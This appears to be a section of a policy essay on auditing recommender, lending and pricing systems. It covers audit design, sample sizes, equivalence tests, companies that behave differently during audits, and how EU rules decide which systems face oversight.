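Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a video app's ranking affects the time people spend on it. An audit could run as follows:

1. Define what the audit will measure. The population could be the app's adult users in Ireland, and the outcome their minutes of use per day. The metric could be the difference between group averages, with a horizon of three months. The action set could contain two alternatives to the current ranking: a chronological feed and a ranking that ignores watch time.
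2. Register these choices and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. An auditor who could choose among 20 unrelated outcomes after the experiment would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect, even if the ranking affected none of them.
3. Compute the sample size. For an average, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ requires about 15.7(σ/δ)² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes and the auditor wants to detect a difference of 2 minutes, each group needs about 3,530 people.
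4. Randomise people to the rankings, or find a natural experiment, such as a new ranking that reached some regions before others. The auditor should generate the random assignments and check that the company followed them.
5. Check for interference, for example by giving the new ranking to 10 per cent of users in some towns and 50 per cent in others, then comparing the people who kept the old one.
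6. Report an estimate and an interval for every registered action, including those with no detectable effect. An auditor who uses the larger of two effects as a lower bound should also widen the intervals, from 95 to 97.5 per cent, to allow for having had two chances to find a large one.

The company must also keep each ranking fixed during the trial or log every change. If it updated its algorithm every two days, a three-month trial would span about 45 versions, and the auditor would not know which one caused the effect.

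### When an audit finds no effect

Suppose the auditor recruits only 200 people per group and finds that the new ranking raises use by 1 minute a day. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 4.9 minutes to a rise of 6.9. The effect is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with an effect more than three times the size the auditor was looking for. A company that wanted to appear harmless could get a non-significant result by keeping the audit small.

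An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the effect is acceptably small. The auditor states in advance the largest acceptable effect, say 2 minutes in either direction, and starts from the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. The auditor can reject this assumption at the 5 per cent level only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. With the 200-person groups, the ranking fails because the interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9. With 4,000 people per group and an estimate of 0.5 minutes, the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6, so the ranking passes.

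A small audit no longer helps the company, because small samples produce wide intervals. If the true effect is zero, the audit needs about 3,850 people per group to give the company an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the effect is 1 minute, which is still within the limit, it needs about 11,100.

The same reasoning applies to audits that look for similarity. Solarova and colleagues propose comparing the personalised adverts that minors' and adults' accounts receive, and concluding that a platform profiles minors if minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of them. With too few accounts, almost any platform would fail this test. The auditor should instead state how large a difference would count as adequate protection and check whether the interval excludes it.

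Passing an equivalence test bounds the average effect of the tested action, but not the operator's performative power. Opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average, and the operator may have a stronger action available.

If the action set is small, an auditor can test every action in it. The auditor can conclude that all the average effects are below the limit only if every test passes, so adding actions does not make false reassurance more likely, though it does make an overall pass less likely. If ten harmless actions each had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing, all ten would pass only 11 per cent of the time. If the set is as large as X's possible rankings, the auditor cannot test every action and would have to assume that the untested ones have no stronger effects than the tested ones.

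### Consent, cost and trade secrets

Volunteers can consent to an experiment that runs in their browsers, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Experiments inside a platform can include everyone, usually without their being asked. For a minor change, such as swapping two search results, general notice and a way to opt out may be enough. Changes that could cause serious harm, or that remove a protection someone has asked for, call for specific consent and independent ethical review.

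Outside experiments are expensive. If each volunteer cost £25 to recruit and pay, the two groups of 4,000 would cost £200,000. A platform would spend much less because it already has the users and testing software. Regulators' time is also scarce, and Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that most of the vetting of researchers falls on a single authority, Ireland's.

Companies treat ranking weights as trade secrets, and publishing moderation rules in full could help people evade them. But an auditor can measure the effect of a ranking without knowing its formula. The company could supply versions labelled A and B, and the auditor would assign people to them and measure the outcomes. Secrecy is more of a problem in choosing which actions to test, because the company could offer the auditor only mild ones. A regulator with confidential access to the list of weights and switches could make that choice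 instead.

### Operators who behave differently during an audit

A company that knows when an audit is running can temporarily change its system, as Meta did around the 2020 election for reasons unrelated to the research. It might also recognise an auditor's bots and show them a milder feed. The company's explanations of its system may be unreliable too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

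Auditors can check a company's records against data from volunteers whose identities the company does not know. If the company has falsified the records of 1 per cent of its users, the chance that 300 randomly chosen volunteers include at least one of those users is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it has falsified the records of only 0.1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent. In practice, volunteers are not a random sample, and a company could falsify the records of people who are unlikely to volunteer.

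This check cannot detect a company that improves its system for everyone during the audit and changes it back afterwards. To catch that, auditors have to return without warning. *Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026), a review of the book *Auditing AI*, recounts how journalists reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers discriminate between users. Facebook repeatedly said it had fixed the problem, but outsiders found new evidence of discrimination each time they tested the system. The US Justice Department did not reach a settlement with the company until 2022. The settlement required Facebook to remove the feature responsible and submit to regular independent audits.

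## Using the measure to decide which systems need oversight

An audit that takes months and thousands of participants is too expensive to repeat for every feed, lender and pricing tool, so regulators need a quicker way to choose which systems to examine. Most current laws base that choice on the number of users, the company's value or a list of particular uses of software. Regulators could also consider performative power, an estimate of how much a system changes people.

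### What triggers oversight now

| Rule | What brings a system or company under it |
|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), strictest tier | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Turnover or market value, plus numbers of end users and business users |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10²⁵ training operations |
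| EU competition law on abuse of dominance | Market power, for which a 50 per cent market share is usually strong evidence |
| New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) | An algorithm that sets prices from customers' personal data |
| California's Assembly Bill 325 (2025) | A pricing tool that two or more businesses share and that uses competitors' data |

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of the EU's population. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox all declared that they had reached it, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission placed them in the strictest tier (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Even a simple user count depends on what it includes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point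 out that ChatGPT's declared 159.1 million search users cover only part of its use.

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The think tank IAI sums up the criteria as market capitalisation, user reach and competitive centrality. The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions over a set period. It must have an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a core service, such as an app store, with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can, after a market investigation, designate a company that does not meet both conditions. The Commission's *Report on the Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services and finds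 no need to revise the law.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring, hiring and school admissions, regardless of how many people a system affects. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act relies partly on the amount of computation used in training. That is a poor guide to influence on a population, since a formula for setting rents can affect many people with hardly any computation. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

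Recent American pricing laws apply based on the tool or data used to set a price. In New York, a seller whose algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price must generally disclose this next to the price. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the tool's prices. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites New York City's hiring rule as an example of mandatory auditing, and that rule also applies to certain tools because of how they are used. A regulator can check most of these facts without finding out whether anyone paid more or lost a job.

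None of these triggers depends on how much a system changes people. The DSA puts TikTok and Wikipedia in the same tier, although TikTok chooses videos for each viewer and Wikipedia shows every reader the same articles.

### Why the EU counts users

The EU considered designating platforms under the Digital Services Act by their effects, but chose a threshold based on user numbers. The General Court set out the reasons in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), where Amazon challenged its designation. Amazon argued that online shops do not cause systemic risks and that lawmakers could have used "qualitative" criteria instead of a number. The Commission had examined criteria that took account of a platform's societal and economic effect, but concluded that judging each platform separately could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute the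 extra time and cost, and the court upheld the user threshold.

Designating a service by its user numbers is faster than waiting for an experiment. Amazon published its user numbers on 17 February 2023, and the European Commission designated it 67 days later, on 25 April. A three-month experiment begun on the day of publication would still have been running. Some services also grow very quickly. Temu opened its EU marketplace in April 2023 and had about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024, according to the Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The Commission describes the user threshold as "exclusively based on reach" and considers it adequate. Its next full evaluation of the Digital Services Act is due by 17 November 2027.

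The court would have struck the rule down only if it had been manifestly inappropriate. That test is lenient towards lawmakers, so the judgment does not establish that counting users is the best method. But the argument about delay is a strong reason for regulators not to replace the user threshold with an experiment. They could still use measured effects to decide which designated services to examine first, and which smaller services to examine at all.

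### The provisions closest to a measured effect

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to a rule about measured effects. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

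An experiment could help to show whether people would otherwise have decided differently, because this is a question about potential outcomes. Suppose 12 per cent of customers buy an expensive warranty when a chatbot shows a false countdown, and 5 per cent buy it when the chatbot does not. The countdown then changed the decisions of at least 7 customers in every 100. An honest discount with the same effect would be legal, because the ban applies only when there is also an improper technique and significant harm.

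Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems which keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's future inputs. A credit model that learns only from the applicants it approved is a likely example. But the article does not require anyone to measure how strong the loop is, and the EU has postponed this duty, among others. The Act's definition of systemic risk for general-purpose models also refers to effects. According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, the risk can arise from a model's reach or from its actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects.

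The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives regulators more latitude to demand measurements. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The article's next paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk. They must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains.

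So far the platforms have provided few measurements. YouTube's assessment mentions screen-time tools in connection with the risk of addictive use by children but, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), does not report whether these tools reduce the risk. Liberties and EPD's *DSA Risk Assessment*, a review of the second-round assessments, found no baselines, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis. Without a counterfactual, a platform can report that teenagers watch for 90 minutes a day but not how many of those minutes are due to its ranking.

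*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the regulators' overview, the European Board's first report, for covering only risks that have already occurred, although the DSA also covers foreseeable ones. Participants in a workshop described in the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* suggested using benchmarks to assess risks under Article 34. The estimated effects of a few named design changes, such as turning off autoplay, could serve as benchmarks without changing the law.

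### What performative power could add

No regulator appears to have adopted performative power as a legal threshold or a routine test. *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the Powermeter search experiment a "first blueprint" for future investigations. The main proposed uses of the measure are screening systems, providing evidence in competition cases, and testing remedies.

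Hardt and colleagues view the measure as a way to flag situations that merit further investigation, because power over people creates the potential to harm them. A regulator using it does not have to define the market first. A regulator that overlooked one of a company's competitors would overstate the company's market share, but the measured effect would still reflect that competitor, because people who can easily switch are harder to steer. However, the experiment would have to last long enough for people to switch, and many of the experiments on search pages did not.

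In competition cases, investigators often have to establish how far a company can direct customers. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, alleges that the company deliberately steers shoppers away from offers outside the "Buy Box", the panel on a product page that features one seller's offer. An investigator could take two sellers with the same price and delivery time, randomly choose which one appears in the box, and compare their sales. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Gummadi, 2024) discusses how regulators could use computer scientists' auditing tools to police digital markets on a large scale.

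Such an experiment would measure Amazon's ability to move sales, but it would not establish why Amazon designed the box as it did or whether shoppers ended up with worse products. Investigators can also use the measure to estimate the effect of something a company has already done, which is closer to what a court has to decide.

The same approach can be used to compare companies. Suppose one search engine can divert 40 per cent of the clicks it sends to a travel site but supplies only 5 per cent of the site's visitors. It can redirect 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 per cent, of the site's traffic. Another can divert only 30 per cent of its clicks but supplies 80 per cent of the visitors, so it can redirect 24 per cent. Control over clicks and a large share of traffic matter only in combination, as in the worked example based on the Google Shopping case.

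Regulators could also use the measure to test remedies. A rule that limited demotions to one place would shrink the action set. Based on the Powermeter estimates, it would reduce the measured power over Google's first result from at least 27 percentage points of clicks to 19, if no other permitted action had a larger effect. A redesigned page that made lower results easier to see could instead weaken the effect of each demotion. A repeat of the experiment would show this if moving down one place now reduced clicks by only 10 points.

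The Commission's review of the DMA shows why this would be useful. It mentions that alternative browsers have reported a surge in use thanks to choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser. If Apple and Google had introduced the screens for randomly chosen users first, the Commission would know how much of the surge the screens had caused.

### Market power and recommendation power

Economists already have measures of market power, but these were designed for markets in which firms sell similar goods at a price. The Lerner index is

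(price − marginal cost) / price

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A shop that charges €50 for something that costs €40 to supply has an index of 0.2. A social media feed is free to its users, so the formula would require dividing by zero. One could calculate the index for the adverts instead, but it would then describe the platform's power over advertisers. Hardt and colleagues add that in digital markets it is often unclear what a competitive market would look like, which leaves nothing to compare a profit margin with.

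The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up squared market shares, has different weaknesses. If the shares are shares of accounts, someone who opened an account years ago and never returned counts as much as someone who uses the service for three hours a day. The index can also be very low for property owners but high for the software that recommends their rents, as the figures for Seattle's rental market showed.

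Recommendation power, a newer concept, is closer to performative power. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) defines it as the overlap of information power and intermediation power. Information power is control over which options users notice, compare and choose. A platform has intermediation power when businesses depend on it to reach those users. A hotel-booking site has both if its ranking guides travellers' choices and hotels have no other good way to reach them. Franck and Peitz conclude that the EU's Digital Markets Act constrains some uses of recommendation power, such as a gatekeeper favouring its own products, but does not regulate the power itself.

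Recommendation power is a legal and economic concept and has no formula. Performative power could measure how strongly a booking site steers customers, but measuring a hotel's dependence on the site would require other evidence, such as how many bookings the hotel could replace if it left. The two concepts also cover different systems, since a lender's credit score can change borrowers' behaviour without recommending anything. The lender may then have performative power but no recommendation power.

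Franck and Peitz also examine what a platform is trying to achieve. They compare independent advice with fifteen other objectives, such as selling adverts or keeping users on the site. Performative power leaves out objectives, which makes it easier to measure, but a regulator deciding whether conduct was abusive may need to know why a platform favoured one offer over another.

### Power without harm

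Regulators can use a measure of power to choose which systems to review, even though power is not the same as harm, as Hardt and colleagues accept. The EU already uses the number of users to decide which companies must assess their risks, and that number does not identify harm either. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary review for the company and the regulator, but it should not lead to a fine.

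Deciding whether an effect is harmful can be harder than measuring it. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, by Franck and Peitz (2026), the estimated effect on welfare can change sign depending on the comparison. Suppose offer A is worth €30 to a shopper and costs €20, while offer B is worth €24 and costs €18. A platform that lists the best match first sells A, and the shopper gains €10. If it listed the cheapest offer first and prices stayed the same, the shopper would buy B and gain only €6. But sellers might then cut their prices to win the top position. If B won it at €11, the shopper would gain €13.

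The new ranking therefore costs the shopper €4 if sellers don't respond, and leaves the shopper €3 better off if they do. A brief experiment in people's browsers keeps prices fixed, so it would measure the €4 loss. That makes such experiments suitable for a first screen but a poor basis for a ruling on harm.

Useful systems also change people. A navigation app that shortened everyone's trip, or a school warning that kept pupils from dropping out, would score highly, and companies might remove helpful features to avoid scrutiny. This would gain them little if the action set included the removed feature. Suppose a lender's reminders cut late payments by 0.7 percentage points, as Sallie Mae's emails about credit scores did in their first year. If the lender stopped sending them and late payments returned to their old level, its performative power would be the same, because it could still change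 the rate by 0.7 points by starting again.

### Who chooses what to measure

The investigator's choice of outcome and action set can determine the result before anyone collects data. For example, a regulator that did not want to oversee X could choose affective polarisation as the outcome, which did not change detectably when people switched between the site's two feeds.

An outcome that looks reasonable can also be the wrong one to measure. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, but the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An audit of how the algorithm changed spending could have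 repeated the mistake by treating cost as the outcome that mattered. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, and to check that the people affected can contest decisions.

Regulators could limit their discretion by publishing the outcomes and actions for each type of system in advance, after a public consultation. Competition authorities already make similar judgements when they decide which products belong to the same market. But a published formula can make a political choice look like a technical one. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, call this "depoliticization". In one of their cases, spam filters greatly improved inboxes, while people largely stopped organising against the way companies governed spam. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the consultation and give outsiders a way to propose new outcomes.

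Scores are also not comparable across domains. For example, 3 extra minutes of video a day and a 1-point rise in loan defaults have no common unit. Dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation provides one, but a shift of 0.1 standard deviations still matters more for deaths than for clicks. Instead of ranking all systems on one scale, governments could set a separate threshold for each outcome, as they do for noise and air pollution. Lawmakers are better placed than statisticians to set these thresholds, because doing so requires judging how much each outcome matters.

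### Systems that nobody has tested

An experiment gives only a lower bound on performative power, so it can flag a system for oversight, but a small measured effect does not show that the system needs none. If regulators examined only systems with large measured effects, companies would have an incentive to prevent measurement.

Regulators could use measurements only to add systems to the list for review. Platforms with more than 45 million users would keep their present duties whatever the experimental results. For smaller services, regulators could treat a refusal to allow testing as a reason for review. A company that wanted to show it had little influence could agree to equivalence tests of a short list of actions that the regulator chose.

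Before deployment, there is no effect to measure. This is a serious limitation, because a regulator might most want to act before a harmful system reaches millions of people. Forecasts from simulations are a weak substitute. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender's score estimated from a model of users was more than twice its true score, and real users are harder to model than simulated ones.

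A platform with 20 million users could release a new feature in stages, first giving it to a random 1 per cent, or 200,000 people, and comparing them with everyone else for two months before releasing it more widely. Regulators could use the DSA's duty to assess important functions before deployment to ask for such a trial as the last step before a full launch. The trial would miss effects that appear only when everyone has the feature, such as changes in what creators post or what rival sellers charge. It would also expose the first users to any harm the feature causes, so it is unsuitable where that harm could be severe or permanent.

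### Large effects on few people

Multiplying an effect by the number of people it reaches draws attention to large platforms. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score for 500 patients a year, and relying on the score raises their death rate from 10 to 14 per cent. That is 20 extra deaths a year, which is far more serious than millions of people watching a few extra minutes of video. An investigator who averaged the effect over a city of a million people would get an increase of 0.002 percentage points, which would look trivial.

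Part of the solution is to define the population as the people the system handles, and to set low thresholds for irreversible outcomes. But small systems are also hard to measure. According to the formula for randomised predictions, a study would need about 1,040 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 10 to 14 per cent. The hospital would need more than four years to treat that many, and by then about 40 patients in the group exposed to the score would have died because of it.

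For such cases, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses is better than any measured trigger, because it covers systems that could cause harm without requiring proof that they have.

### An illustrative two-stage rule

The following rule is an illustration, not a proposal from any regulator. The regulator first multiplies the number of people a system reaches by the system's measured average effect on an outcome. If the total exceeds the threshold for that outcome, the regulator then reviews the system for harm.

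Three hypothetical AI systems are deployed in one EU country. A video feed has 10 million users, a lender's credit model sets terms for 40,000 borrowers, and a rent-pricing tool sets the rents of 200,000 households. For each system, researchers have used an experiment or natural experiment to estimate the effect of one realistic change. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the estimates as exact.

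| Measure | Feed | Lender | Rent tool | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or households reached | 10,000,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 | Feed |
| Change in monthly payments, each | €0.10 | €30 | €20 | Lender |
| Change in monthly payments, total | €1.0 million | €1.2 million | €4.0 million | Rent tool |
| Change in share in arrears | 0 | 3 points | 0.4 points | Lender |
| Change in number in arrears | 0 | 1,200 | 800 | Lender |
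| Change in hours of use per day, total | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | Feed |

Each deployment ranks first on at least one measure. The feed reaches the most people and has the largest total effect on time, because 3 extra minutes a day for each of 10 million people adds up to 500,000 hours a day. The rent tool moves the most money. The lender has the largest effect on each person and pushes the most people into arrears, although it reaches the fewest.

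If the only threshold is €2 million a month, the regulator selects only the rent tool. Adding a threshold of 1,000 people in arrears adds the lender, and adding one of 250,000 hours a day adds the feed. The choice of outcomes therefore affects the result more than the precision of the estimates does. A regulator that kept adding outcomes would eventually select almost every system and gain nothing from screening.

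Current EU law would treat the three systems differently. The feed has well under 45 million users, so the DSA's strictest tier would not apply to it. The lender's model is on the AI Act's high-risk list and will face the corresponding duties from December 2027, regardless of its effect. The rent tool meets neither condition, although a competition authority could investigate it if landlords used it to collude.

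Real estimates would have margins of error. If the regulator used the lower end of each 95 per cent interval, companies would again benefit from small trials. Suppose the lender's change raises arrears from 10 to 13 per cent, but the lender tests it on only 500 people per group. The interval would run from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the lender would not be selected. With 8,000 people per group, the interval would run from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. The lower end would then imply 800 more people in arrears, still below the threshold of 1,000. The regulator would have to account for this when setting the minimum trial size and the threshold.

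In the harm review, the regulator would check different things for each system. For the rent tool, it could check whether higher rents reflected higher costs, and whether more flats stood empty. For the lender, it could check whether the people who fell into arrears had been charged more than their risk justified, and whether other borrowers had gained from cheaper loans. For the feed, it could offer users a free choice between the two rankings. If most of them, including the heaviest users, kept the one that added 3 minutes a day, and their sleep and mood had not suffered, the regulator might close the case and spend its time on the lender, even though the lender reached only 1/250 as many people.
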